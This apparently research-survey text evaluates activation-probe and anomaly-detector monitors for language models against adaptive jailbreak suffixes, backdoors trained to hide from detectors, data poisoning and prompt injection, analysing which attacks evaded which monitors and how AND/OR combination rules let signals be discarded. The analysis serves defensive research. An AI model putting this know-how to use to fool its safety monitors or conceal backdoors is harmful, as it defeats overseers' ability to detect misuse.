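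The two-dimensional example from the geometry section shows why a slight difference between probes can matter. An attacker who lowered the first coordinate to zero while still causing harm had a second coordinate of 9.3. The original probe reads only the first coordinate, so it scores this point at 0. A new probe reading the direction (0.96, 0.28), about 16 degrees away, scores it at 2.6, which is above the threshold of 2.326. An attacker who lowers one probe's score may move the harm signal to another direction, and a probe tilted toward that direction can detect it.

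The researchers solved this by training the model against a few dozen probes at once while pushing those probes to read orthogonal directions. This left little signal for the defender's new probe to detect. The signal that a linear probe can learn from ordinary training data therefore seems to occupy only a small part of the 4,096-dimensional space.

Examples of the hidden behaviour would help a defender. Keenan and colleagues found that probes trained on labelled evasion attempts could again detect their model's evasions. But a defender who has such examples already knows about the behaviour the monitor was supposed to reveal.

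### What this says about prompts

An attacker who retrains the model can create an activation that allows harmful output while evading both detectors, whereas one who only optimizes a suffix has to find an activation the model can already produce. Retraining makes this possible because it changes which activations lead to harm and which inputs produce them. For example, the model could learn a separate representation of "answer this harmful request" that it uses only after the trigger. The original model may have no such representation that a prompt could activate.

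The result shows that the same network, with somewhat different weights, can give harmful answers that look neither harmful nor unusual to detectors like these. This rules out a strong form of the case for pairing, which holds that every harmful answer must look like one or the other. It doesn't show that a prompt could get such answers from the original weights.

In one respect, though, the backdoor attacker had the harder task. Suffix attackers in the earlier experiments optimized against the exact detector they would face, while the backdoor attacker had to fool detectors that did not exist yet. This makes it hard to estimate from the backdoor results how often a suffix aimed at both detectors would work. For input-based probes, the suffix experiment is better evidence, because a suffix aimed at the Gaussian detector fooled these probes without any change to the model's weights. For generation-based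 probes, the backdoor result is only indirect evidence that a joint attack could succeed.

### TED and Beatrix

Bailey and colleagues also tested two anomaly detectors designed specifically to catch backdoors. Both detectors came from work on classifiers, and the researchers consulted the detectors' designers before adapting them to a language model.

Beatrix looks at how features vary together. As *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes, it arranges a layer's activations for one input as a matrix v, with a row for each feature and a column for each position in the image, and computes

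G = vvᵀ

Each entry of the Gram matrix G measures how strongly two features are active in the same places. Higher-order versions first raise the activations to a power to emphasise the strongest ones. An input is suspicious if its values are outliers among those of clean inputs that received the same label. Hiding the backdoor from the Gaussian detector and the VAE also hid it from Beatrix, at least when Beatrix was applied to the prompt.

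Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) follows an input through the layers. At each layer, it sorts a set of clean reference inputs by how close their activations are to those of the new input, then records the rank of the nearest one with the same predicted label:

TED(x) = [K₁(x), K₂(x), …, K_N(x)]

Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label a picture of a cat as an aeroplane. In the early layers, the picture's nearest neighbours are probably other cats, so the nearest aeroplane might rank 40th. By the last layer, it might rank 1st. For an ordinary picture of an aeroplane, the nearest other aeroplane would rank near the top in almost every layer. TED fits an outlier detector to the rank sequences of clean inputs and flags inputs whose sequences don't fit.

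In the backdoor experiment, the attacker targeted every detector except TED, which uses ranks. Ranks change in jumps, so they provide no gradient to follow. Hiding from the other detectors did not fool the version of TED that read the answer, which performed better on the hidden backdoor than on the ordinary one. The appendix gives conflicting accounts of the version that read the prompt, stating in one place that no hiding transferred to TED and in another that some did.

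Bailey and colleagues suggest that the attack may have created anomalies that TED can detect but a VAE cannot. One possible explanation is that their Gaussian detector and VAE score each layer separately, so an attacker can evade both by making each layer look ordinary on its own. For example, the activations might resemble those of a cooking question in one layer and a travel question in the next. Neither layer would raise the average score, but the sequence would be odd, and TED could detect it because it compares neighbours across layers.

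That doesn't make TED robust, since nobody in this experiment tried to fool it. The researchers expect that an attacker could build a smooth approximation of TED and train against that. Researchers had also weakened TED in image classifiers by tampering with the training data alone. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from several of TED's designers, tested TED against two poisoning attacks intended to make triggered images look like clean ones. TED's recall, inferred from the paper's precision and F1 scores, ranged from 45% to 96% across two datasets, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of clean images.

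Mo and colleagues' improved detector, TED-LaST, fits a separate outlier model to each label and gives more weight to layers that separate the labels well. Its recall was between 91% and nearly 100%. A further variant, *TED++* (2025), had reported AUROCs above 95% in almost all tests against nine backdoor attacks. TED-LaST's gains depend on a fixed set of labels, which a chatbot's free-form answers don't provide. Mo and colleagues also let their attackers change only the training data, so an attacker who controls the whole training process might do better.

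### When the attacker controls only some of the data

An attacker who can insert examples into a training set but doesn't run the training can't add a penalty for detector scores. In Bailey and colleagues' poisoning experiment, this attacker chose only the trigger and the number of poisoned examples. The backdoor made the model reply with a fixed hostile sentence. The researchers tested only anomaly detectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether such an attacker can evade both types of detector.

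They compared the fixed string with a subtler trigger. Every request came with a short biography of the user, and the backdoor was meant to activate only if the user was a software engineer. The model had to infer the user's profession from the text and distinguish software engineers from, for example, computer science professors.

Both the Gaussian detector and TED had lower recall with the subtler trigger and with fewer poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples had a clearer effect than their share of the data. The researchers used the layer that gave the defender the best results, so a defender who had to guess the layer might have done worse. Detectors that read activations from the answer did no better than chance, and the VAE and Beatrix also did poorly on activations from the prompt.

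The same choices made the backdoor less reliable. A well-learned backdoor with the simple trigger responded to 99% of triggered inputs, while two better-hidden ones responded to 65% and 60%. Some poisoned models evaded every detector while responding to more than half of triggered inputs and fewer than 0.5% of normal ones. But to achieve this dependably, the attacker would have to guess details of someone else's training run, such as how many times it passes over the data. An attacker who runs the training faces no comparable loss of reliability, given the 94.9% success rate.

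### Later tests

Later work has repeated parts of these experiments. Keenan and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model can hide from both types of detector. They trained a model against a probe and Mahalanobis distance, and it evaded both, but they dictated its final responses. They also refitted probes to the activations of a copy trained without the distance penalty. The new probes caught about 15% of that copy's evasive responses, compared with 4% for the old ones.

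In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) replicated the backdoor attack more directly on Gemma 2-2B, a smaller model. They hid the backdoor only from Mahalanobis distance and tested no harmfulness probe. The backdoor again produced a fixed hostile sentence. The table gives each detector's AUROC for three backdoors.

| Detector | Simple trigger | Software engineer trigger | Simple trigger, hidden from Mahalanobis distance |
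|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 94.3% | 55.4% | 66.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, vectors scaled to equal length | 95.3% | 58.1% | 85.3% |
| VAE | 95.6% | 45.4% | 36.5% |
| TED | 97.2% | 76.1% | 91.0% |
| Functional attribution | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |

The hidden backdoor worked on every test input, so hiding it again did not make it less reliable. But the concealment depended on the exact detector. Scaling the vectors to equal length recovered much of the lost detection, and TED still did well. For the VAE, an AUROC below 50% means that triggered inputs usually looked more ordinary than clean ones. This resembles the overshoot proposed earlier for suffixes, in which an attack removes more of the deviation than necessary. For every detector except the VAE, the software engineer trigger hid the backdoor better than the deliberate attack, which supports the poisoning result.

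Keenan and colleagues propose functional attribution, which uses the model's loss instead of its activations. The loss measures how little probability the model assigns to its own answer. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss varies for each input. Inputs that rely on the same internal mechanisms should have losses that rise and fall together. If an input's loss barely correlates with those of trusted inputs, the model is probably using different mechanisms to process it.

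The near-perfect scores come from attacks that didn't target this method, so they don't show how well it would work against attacks that did. It also takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2-2B, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a fast activation monitor with a low threshold to choose which inputs to check. This is effectively an AND rule, so if a backdoor is hidden well enough from the activation monitor, the slower method would never check the inputs that trigger it.

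## Attacks made of real tokens: weaker evidence, and the effect of the combination rule

Someone typing into a chatbot can't insert arbitrary vectors, because the model looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table, which in Llama 3 has about 128,000 rows. An attacker limited to real tokens picks one row per position, while an attacker with an embedding suffix can set all 4,096 numbers in each embedding freely. Token suffixes are a tiny subset of embedding suffixes, so limiting the attacker to them shrinks R, the set of activations the attacker can bring about. Joint evasion may therefore be impossible with text even if it is possible with embeddings.

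### How much the restriction matters

A suffix of 20 tokens can take about 10¹⁰² different values, which is far too many to search exhaustively. But they are too few to fill a 4,096-dimensional activation space, since spreading them evenly would give only about 1.06 distinct values per dimension. If only 50 directions mattered to the detectors and to the model's answer, the same suffixes would give about 110 values per direction, and using only real tokens would restrict the attacker much less. So we can't tell from the size of the vocabulary alone whether text can reach the activations an attacker needs.

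Even when a suitable suffix exists, it can be hard to find. In Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard token attack, the gradient only suggests which token swaps might help, and the attacker has to run the model to check them. A token attack can therefore fail either because no suitable suffix exists or because the search missed it. The second possibility should be taken seriously because, in the image experiments, several detectors that looked strong had only been tested against weak optimizers.

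### Suffixes fitted to one request

With gray-box access, Bailey and colleagues searched for a separate token suffix for each of 20 harmful requests. The attack partly evaded every probe but worked less well than the embedding attack. They also looked for a universal token suffix that would evade a probe on any request, and found none that worked.

The experiment can't show how much of the gap between the two attacks is due to the restriction to real tokens. The token attacker also had no gradients, which made the search harder, and could fit each suffix to one request, which made it easier. A white-box token attack might have done considerably better.

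Twenty requests is also a small sample. If a probe caught 10 of 20 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 27% to 73%. A sample this small is enough to show that real tokens can lower a probe's recall, but not to rank the probes by how well they resisted the attacks.

Bailey and colleagues' most worrying result for a paired defence is that an attack on the Gaussian anomaly detector also fooled input-based probes. They report such transfer between monitors only for embedding suffixes, not for real tokens.

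The failure to find a universal suffix helps the defender in practice. A universal suffix could be posted online for anyone to paste after any request. Without one, an attacker has to run a new search for each request, with access to the scores every time. Universal token suffixes can be hard to find even when there is no monitor to evade. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, studied prompt injection, in which text in the input gets a model to abandon its developer's instructions. They optimized one token suffix on 20 attack prompts and added it to 280 others, which lowered the model's compliance with those 280 from 28% to 10%.

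### White-box attacks on single detectors

Token attacks do much better with full access. Zhang and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of four published detectors on two older open models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. They set the detectors' thresholds to flag 5% of benign prompts. The table compares each detector's recall on ordinary GCG attacks with its recall on attacks that targeted it.

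| Detector | What it scores | Ordinary attacks | Targeted, Llama 2 | Targeted, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity of activations to a refusal direction | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| HSF | Last-layer activations, with a small neural network | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| SaP | Activations at one layer, with several linear boundaries | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | Gradients instead of activations | 71% | 12% | 0% |

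The targeted attacks produced harmful answers 57% to 81% of the time on Llama 2 and 81% to 92% of the time on Vicuna. The 5% threshold favors the defender more than the 1% threshold that Bailey and colleagues used, because recall at 1% could only have been the same or lower.

HSF is the closest of the four to an MLP harmfulness probe. On Llama 2 it caught 28% of the attacks aimed at it. This is the best result under targeted attack, but a modest one, because HSF caught only 38% of the attacks that weren't aimed at it. HiddenDetect's detection rate fell far more than HSF's.

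SaP says something about combining detectors. It defines a safe region by a set of linear inequalities on the activation h,

φⱼᵀh ≤ ξⱼ for every j

and flags the input if any inequality fails. In effect, it is an OR rule over many linear probes. The attack still reduced its recall to zero on both models. Zhang and colleagues explain that satisfying all the inequalities leaves an attacker a lot of freedom in a high-dimensional space. If there are fewer inequalities than dimensions, some directions are orthogonal to every φⱼ, and an activation can move any distance along them without changing a single score. An OR rule over detectors of the same kind, reading the same layer, may therefore add little.

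Zhang and colleagues' own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, did much better, but it tracks a prompt across all the layers, so it belongs with the merged detectors. None of their attacks had to fool two detectors with the same prompt, so the recalls don't show whether joint evasion is possible.

### An anomaly detector that missed attacks not aimed at it

The four detectors above all learn from harmful examples or from refusals. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested a detector fitted only to safe text. It represents activations with the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder and groups the safe examples into clusters. The anomaly score is the distance from a new activation to the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the features most often active in safe text. The detector reads the last token of the model's answer.

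On ordinary unsafe text, this worked slightly better than Mahalanobis distance but much worse than a linear probe trained on labelled examples. The table shows recall at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over three kinds of unsafe text.

| Model | Local-sparsity detector | Mahalanobis distance | Supervised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46% | 41% | 91% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 29% | 26% | 88% |

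Chen and colleagues then ran a token-suffix attack on 50 harmful requests per model. The attack targeted only the model's tendency to refuse and had no term for the anomaly score. It succeeded on 49 requests with Llama 3 and 47 with Qwen2, and the detector flagged none of the 100 attempts.

A detector with 46% recall would almost never miss 50 attacks in a row, so either the threshold in this test was much stricter or these attacks produced activations unusually close to normal. The second explanation is plausible because safe and unsafe inputs within a cluster activate nearly the same features, with a median overlap of at least 94% on all six models tested. The unsafe inputs can be distinguished only by how strongly those features are active, so an attack that happens to keep the strengths within the normal range would be hard to detect.

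The usual argument for pairing is that the anomaly detector catches attacks that the probe's training data didn't cover. In this experiment, attacks that weren't designed to evade the anomaly detector got past it every time. A probe might well have caught them, since Bailey and colleagues' generation-based probes caught most jailbreaks that weren't designed to evade those probes. But Chen and colleagues did not run their linear probe on the attacks, so it is unknown how many would have evaded both.

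They present their detector as a way to detect new kinds of unsafe input from people who aren't trying to evade it. They don't claim that it resists attackers who target it.

### JBShield and the AND rule

JBShield combines two scores, and an attack on it shows how each score responded. The first measures how far the activations of the last prompt token lie along a toxic direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The second uses a jailbreak direction, which separates jailbreaks from the plain harmful requests they disguise. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should raise only the toxic score and so go unflagged, but the model would normally refuse it anyway.

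Both directions come from labelled examples, so JBShield is not a probe paired with an anomaly detector. The lesson concerns the combination rule.

The JBShield paper reported that no adaptive GCG attack succeeded against JBShield on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar later tried several such attacks on 100 harmful requests, with full access to the model and the defence. The percentages in the table are shares of the suffixes each search produced.

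| What the attack tried to lower | Suffixes produced | Toxic score high | Jailbreak score high | Harmful answer, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 98 | 93% | 100% | 6% |
| Jailbreak score | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic score | 94 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both scores | 98 | 72% | 28% | 14% |
| Refusal and toxic score | 88 | 0% | 100% | 53% |

Lowering the jailbreak score was trivial, and all 100 suffixes evaded JBShield, but none produced a harmful answer. The attack would rank first in the table if only evasions were counted.

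Derya and Sunar chose the combination in the last row as their final attack, and its 53.4% success rate is their headline figure. But it succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests, the same number as lowering the toxic score alone. Adding the goal of suppressing refusal reduced the number of suffixes the search produced from 94 to 88 and raised the share that worked from half to 53.4%. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples and repeated the attack, the rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, or roughly 38 to 59 requests, so the attack's success didn't depend on one unlucky set of thresholds.

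In the final attack, the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every suffix, and joint evasion was 0%. That score was enough to detect the attack, but JBShield's AND rule discarded it.

### What an OR rule would have caught

An OR rule with the same thresholds would have flagged all 88 suffixes from the final attack and every suffix in the other rows. When the attack tried to lower both scores, 72% of the suffixes had a high toxic score and 28% had a high jailbreak score, which together account for all 98. The search stopped once JBShield no longer flagged the prompt, so almost none can have had both scores high, and nearly every suffix must have had exactly one high score.

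This doesn't show that an OR rule would have withstood an attack designed for it. The search stopped as soon as one score fell far enough for the prompt to pass, whereas an attacker facing an OR rule would keep searching for a prompt that lowered both scores enough.

There is some reason to think such an attacker would struggle. When Derya and Sunar lowered the toxic score, the jailbreak score rose sharply, and token swaps that reduced one score tended to raise the other. If that held for every suffix made of real tokens, no suffix could pass both. But the two scores may conflict only along the path this optimizer took. Conflicting goals also hindered the first attacks on image detectors, and better methods got around them. The results weakly suggest the same could happen here. A version of the attack on both scores that gave more weight to the toxic score reached 40%, compared with 14% for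 the version in the table, but it left the jailbreak score high.

JBShield's second stage partly tests the use of one score without the other. It changes the activations during processing instead of blocking the prompt. It adds the toxic direction when the toxic score is high and subtracts the jailbreak direction when the jailbreak score is high. Derya and Sunar describe these corrections as independent of the AND rule, so a high jailbreak score is enough to trigger one. With this stage running, the final attack's success rate fell from 53.4% to 30.7%. The jailbreak score was still useful when the AND rule kept it from triggering a block, although steering the model was much less effective than blocking the prompt would have been.

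### The price in false alarms

The two rules need different thresholds. Suppose each score exceeds its threshold on 10% of benign prompts, independently of the other. The AND rule then flags 1% of benign prompts and the OR rule flags 19%.

To bring the OR rule's false-alarm rate back to about 1%, the defender has to cut each score's own rate to about 0.5%. If benign scores follow a bell curve, that moves each threshold from 1.28 to 2.58 standard deviations above the benign average. The jailbreak score would then miss any attack input that had cleared its old threshold by less than 1.3 standard deviations. Derya and Sunar's attack raised the jailbreak score sharply, so an OR rule might still catch many of their suffixes. But they give no false-alarm rate for such a rule, so it is unknown how many it would catch with acceptably few false alarms.

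These sums also depend on benign traffic resembling the data used to set the thresholds. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of ordinary benign prompts. HSF flagged 32% of the dangerous-sounding prompts and HiddenDetect flagged 6%. Under an OR rule, this pair would flag between 32% and 38%.

Unfamiliar harmless text causes the same problem for anomaly detectors. Chen and colleagues tested their detector on two benign datasets it had not been fitted to. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text, it flagged 16% of the new text on Llama 3 and 92% on Qwen2-1.5B. An OR rule would have made the Qwen2-1.5B system useless for users who send such text, however good the probe was. Adjusting the score separately in each cluster reduced the false alarms to 4.1% or less on all six models, but it required labelled examples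 of both unsafe text and the new benign text, which a defender who adds an anomaly detector because labels are scarce may not have.

An AND rule avoids most of these false alarms, so it is a reasonable choice when attackers are not expected to know about the defence.

### A second detector that reads the text

Bailey and colleagues' probes and Gaussian detector read the same activations, which may partly explain why one attack could fool both. Wen and colleagues compared an activation probe with a detector that reads only the text. The task was to detect prompt injection, not harmful requests, in a customer-service chatbot built on Qwen3-4B.

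To choose which layer the probe should read, they took cases where the model was complying with an injection and replaced its activation at one layer with the average from runs in which it had resisted. This had little effect before layer 19. At layer 24 it stopped the model from complying in about 90% of cases, so the activations there contain whatever decides its behaviour. A linear probe on that layer reached an AUROC of 99.3%, even though the benign examples used vocabulary typical of injections. A published text classifier reached 70.9%.

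The probe also detected injections disguised only by changes in spelling. When Wen and colleagues replaced letters with similar-looking digits, the probe on layer 24 caught all of the injections, while a probe on layer 1 caught 13.3%.

They then used a white-box token attack to lower the layer-24 probe's score:

| Detector | Recall before the attack | Recall after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe, at 5% false positives | 100% | 48% |
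| Text classifier | 62.5% | 60.0% |

The model still complied with the injections, so reading a layer that strongly influences the model's behaviour was not enough to make the probe robust. As in the two-dimensional example, the probe's direction at that layer can differ slightly from the one the behaviour depends on.

The attack barely affected the text classifier. If both recalls were measured on the same inputs, between 0% and 40% of attacks pass both detectors, or about 21% if the detectors' misses are independent. The probe alone would miss 52%. Adding the weaker text classifier therefore catches at least 12 of those 52 percentage points, and possibly all of them. It again increases false alarms, to up to 10% of benign inputs if each detector flags 5%.

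The samples are probably small. The smallest test set that gives recalls of exactly 62.5% and 60.0% has 40 inputs, and at that size the text classifier made one fewer detection. The result is good evidence that the attack didn't transfer strongly, but it isn't enough to tell a small effect from none.

Wen and colleagues' attack also had no term for the text classifier. An attacker who added one would need wording that passes the classifier and also produces harmless-looking activations. This may be harder than evading two detectors that read the same vectors, since a string of tokens that produces such activations may look odd as text. But fluent jailbreaks already pass perplexity filters, so adding a text detector doesn't guarantee that an attack will be caught either. Wen and colleagues recommend using their probe alongside other defences, not on its own.

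## Detectors that merge the two signals, and how well they were tested

A defender can combine a probe and an anomaly detector into a single detector, which reduces the activations to a few features connected with harm or refusal and then measures how unusual their pattern is. With fewer features, dilution is less of a problem than it is for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Two detectors from 2026 take this approach, and their designers reported that both resisted attackers who knew how the detectors worked.

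### A fingerprint of refusal

Derya and Sunar designed Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) after defeating JBShield. It uses the refusal direction, a mean-difference direction between harmful and harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues had shown that adding this direction to a chat model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that removing it stops refusals of harmful ones. RTV computes a refusal direction r at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It then takes the cosine similarity between that direction and the activation h of each of the last five prompt tokens:

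F(l, p) = cos(r_l, h_l,p)

for layer l and token p. Three layers and five tokens give 15 numbers between −1 and 1, which together form the prompt's fingerprint.

The defender fits one Gaussian to the fingerprints of 100 harmless prompts and another to those of 100 plainly harmful ones, using shrinkage and no jailbreaks. RTV scores a new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of the two clusters:

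M = min(d₊, d₋), flag if M > T

Here d₊ is the distance to the harmless cluster, d₋ is the distance to the harmful cluster, and T is the threshold. RTV is designed to detect prompts that resemble neither cluster, so it lets plain harmful requests through, as JBShield does.

The attack that beat JBShield produces such prompts. At layer 18, harmless prompts have positive similarity to the plotted refusal direction, harmful prompts have negative similarity, and the attacked prompts fall near zero. By layer 32 the attacked prompts have moved back towards the harmful ones, so the suffix changed the layer it was aimed at more than the layers after it. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* describes something similar in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, where a sparse pattern linked to refusal often persisted in earlier activations even when an attack had suppressed the final refusal signal.

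The median score M was 7.1 for attacked prompts and 2.7 for both harmless and harmful ones. The gap in squared distance is about 43, nearly eight times the standard deviation for an ideal 15-dimensional Gaussian. Over the model's 4,096 raw coordinates, the same gap would be less than half the standard deviation.

### What RTV caught

RTV caught all 164 attacked prompts at a 5% false-positive rate and 81% of them at 1%. The 5% is an average: RTV flagged 7% of the 100 harmless test prompts and 3% of the 100 harmful ones. The 1% figure depends on the two highest-scoring prompts out of 200, so the 81% could change a lot with a different sample.

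A fingerprint from a single layer was enough to catch most of the attacked prompts. At 5% false positives, layer 18 alone caught 98% of them, and layer 32 alone caught 95%. RTV's improvement over JBShield probably came mostly from the scoring rule. JBShield passes a prompt once its toxic score is low enough, whereas RTV treats a value between the harmless and harmful ranges as suspicious.

Derya and Sunar tested RTV on nine types of ordinary jailbreak, with 50 prompts each, at a 5% false positive rate. RTV caught every prompt in five of the types, including requests translated into Zulu or encoded in Base64. But it caught only 88% of GCG attacks, 72% of AutoDAN attacks and 58% of PAIR attacks, while JBShield caught 98%, 97% and 77%. The comparison favours JBShield, which needs 30 examples of each attack type, whereas RTV needs none.

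Derya and Sunar report that PAIR's fluent prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts. Anomaly detection is usually weak against such inputs, and basing the features on refusal did not remove this weakness.

### The claimed conflict between compliance and looking harmless

Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with token suffixes, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model, the fingerprint and the threshold. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and RTV did not flag the prompt. One version suppressed refusal at layer 18 and succeeded on 4% of prompts. Another suppressed it at layers 18 and 32 and succeeded on 7%, but used 13 times as much compute as the attack on JBShield. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the 7% runs from about 3% to 14%.

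The factor of 13 comes mostly from searches that failed after using up much of their budget. The successful searches in the stronger attack took only about 4.6 times as many steps as the average attack on JBShield, so an attacker who gave up sooner would use fewer steps.

Derya and Sunar attribute the low success rates to a conflict between suppressing refusal, which means moving the layer-18 activation away from the refusal direction, and producing a harmless fingerprint, which requires positive similarity to that direction. If they are right, an attacker could rarely achieve both.

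Derya and Sunar's own plots suggest the opposite. At layer 18, harmful prompts start with negative similarity to the refusal direction, and the attack on JBShield raised it to near zero, closer to the harmless range. One would expect this shift, since the model does not refuse harmless prompts. The confusion may come from a reversed sign. Derya and Sunar define the refusal direction as the harmful average minus the harmless one, which should give harmful prompts the higher similarity, but in the plots they have the lower one.

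The outcomes also show no conflict between looking harmless and getting the model to comply. The model complied with about 95% of the attacked prompts, including all of the few that evaded RTV. If looking harmless made compliance harder, the model should have refused some of those few.

The requirements at different layers could still conflict. A suffix that makes layer 18 look harmless must also keep layer 32 looking harmless while the model prepares to answer a harmful request. This is a more plausible reason for RTV to be hard to evade, and it fits the drift in the plots. But the attack that also suppressed refusal at layer 32 had only three more successes than the one that didn't, which is too few to show whether controlling the later layer helps.

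### An attack term with the wrong sign

As printed, the attack's objective doesn't do what the text describes. The attacker minimizes a refusal term plus

λ / (d₊² + ε)

where λ is a positive weight and ε a tiny constant. Derya and Sunar describe this term as pushing the fingerprint towards the harmless cluster. But at a distance of 3 it equals 0.11λ and at a distance of 7 only 0.02λ, so minimizing it pushes the fingerprint away.

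The formula may be a misprint. If the code penalized large distances, as the text describes, the 7% would be much stronger evidence for RTV. If the code matches the formula, the distance term worked against the attack, and the low success rate is only weak evidence about the detector. In a pilot on 20 prompts, the smallest weight tested worked best. This is consistent with the term hindering the attack, though a real conflict between the goals could produce the same pattern.

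PAIR's results are another reason to suspect that the adaptive attacks were weak. PAIR uses no information about RTV, yet 42% of its prompts passed. If only one in six of those prompts produced a harmful answer, PAIR would succeed as often as the strongest adaptive attack.

An adaptive test that works usually gives a clearer result. In image experiments, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis detector caught every attack not designed to evade it. When the attack included a small penalty on Mahalanobis distance, detection fell to 0% while at least 99% of attacks still succeeded. A second detector, fitted to separate data, failed in the same way. A useful check for RTV would be to drop the jailbreak goal and test whether the search can make a harmful prompt's fingerprint look harmless. If it can't, the problem is the optimizer, not a conflict between jailbreaking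 the model and evading the detector.

### The other accepted cluster

Both attacks on RTV aimed at the harmless cluster, but an attacker could instead aim at the harmful one if it is easier to reach. RTV flags a prompt only when its distances to both clusters exceed the threshold, so a prompt close to either one passes. This is logically an AND rule, although Derya and Sunar present RTV as free of JBShield's AND rule.

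Attackers may find the harmful cluster hard to use, because the model will probably refuse most prompts whose fingerprint is typical of refused requests. Still, 15 similarities don't fully determine what the model will do, and the attacked prompts were already drifting towards the harmful profile by layer 32. Any plain harmful request that the model happens to answer would also pass. Adding a harmfulness probe under an OR rule might stop prompts from passing this way, since the probe should catch those that look harmful.

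Derya and Sunar tested RTV on only one model and left open whether it resists attacks with embedding suffixes. An attacker using these suffixes sets thousands of numbers at each position and has to match a fingerprint of only 15 numbers. Embedding suffixes have already defeated the Gaussian detector on raw activations, so RTV's resistance to token suffixes is weak evidence that it would resist embedding suffixes.

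### Ranking a prompt's neighbours

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), compares a new prompt's activations with stored activations from 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts, none of them jailbreaks. A quarter of the benign prompts sound dangerous. At each layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 references by their distance from the new prompt's last-token activation and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones.

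Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this average as

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σⱼ mⱼ

where k is 10 and mⱼ is the number of harmful references closer than the j-th nearest benign one. If no harmful reference gets in between, the ten benign neighbours hold positions 1 to 10 and r is 5.5. If four harmful references are closer than any benign one, the benign neighbours hold positions 5 to 14 and r is 9.5.

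A prompt's r values across the layers form its trajectory. MTK scores the trajectory with an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that splits the data at random and treats points as unusual if a few splits separate them from the rest. MTK trains the forest only on benign trajectories. The information about harm therefore comes from the labelled references, and the forest detects whether the trajectory is unusual.

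Zhang and colleagues expect a benign prompt to stay near benign references in every layer. A jailbreak contains both a harmful request and a disguise, so its neighbours should be harmful in some layers and benign in others. In their example, AutoDAN jailbreaks were closest to harmful prompts around layers 16 to 20 and moved towards benign ones after about layer 22.

MTK averaged an AUROC of about 94% across ten types of jailbreak and four models, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. But the share of ordinary GCG attacks it caught fell from 93% at a 5% false positive rate to 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

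Ranks also discard how far an activation is from the references, which an ordinary anomaly detector uses. An activation could lie far from every reference and still get the lowest possible r if the benign references were closer than the harmful ones. MTK's accepted region therefore has no outer limit in the raw activations, much like a linear probe's. Mahalanobis distance would catch such activations, so MTK doesn't replace a detector that measures distance.

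### The 85% detection rate

The abstract of the MTK paper reports that the detector still catches 85% of attacks under adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues give that figure both for recall against a single attack on Vicuna-7B and for an average over 27 settings on Llama-2-7B (three attack objectives with nine weightings each). Recall was 76% for the Llama 2 attack in their main comparison of detectors.

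MTK's average recall overstates its performance, because in seven of the 27 settings the attack jailbroke the model at most 5% of the time. MTK caught every prompt in those seven settings, and its average recall across the other 20 is 80%.

The table summarizes the 27 settings. The last two columns concern prompts that both jailbreak the model and escape detection. One gives the eASR that Zhang and colleagues report, and the other gives the highest share of such prompts possible in any one setting, given the separate rates.

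| What the attack imitated | Jailbreak rate | MTK's recall | Highest eASR | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benign references as a group | 21–67% | 29–100% | 18% | 38% |
| The nearest benign reference | 0–75% | 75–100% | 19% | 25% |
| Benign references, while avoiding harmful ones | 54–72% | 71–95% | 18% | 29% |

In each of these settings, the share of prompts that both jailbroke the model and evaded detection could be as low as zero, so the attack may never have worked or may have worked more than a third of the time. The range is narrower on Vicuna, where the attack jailbroke the model 88% of the time and MTK caught 85% of the prompts, which puts the share between 3% and 15%.

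The samples were probably small as well. Of the 19 recalls below 100%, 16 match a whole number of prompts out of 21, rounded to the nearest percent. If a recall of 76% means 16 out of 21, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 89%, and the differences between many of the settings could be due to chance.

### Did the ranks hide the signal from the attacker?

Like TED, MTK uses ranks, which give an attacker no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked MTK through three substitutes based on distance. They regard the third as the strongest because it most directly approximates the ranks. It takes the average squared distance to the benign references and subtracts the average squared distance to the harmful ones. At each layer, if μ_b and μ_h are the benign and harmful averages,

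avg‖h − benign‖² − avg‖h − harmful‖² = 2hᵀ(μ_h − μ_b) + constant

The ‖h‖² terms cancel, which leaves the score of a mean-difference probe. The attack on MTK was therefore in effect an attack on a linear probe at every layer. The ranks depend on which references are closest, and a low probe score doesn't determine that, although it makes benign neighbours more likely.

The first substitute similarly simplifies to the squared distance from the benign average plus a constant, which makes it a crude anomaly detector that ignores how much each direction varies. The experiments therefore targeted something like an anomaly detector in one attack and a probe in another, but never both together.

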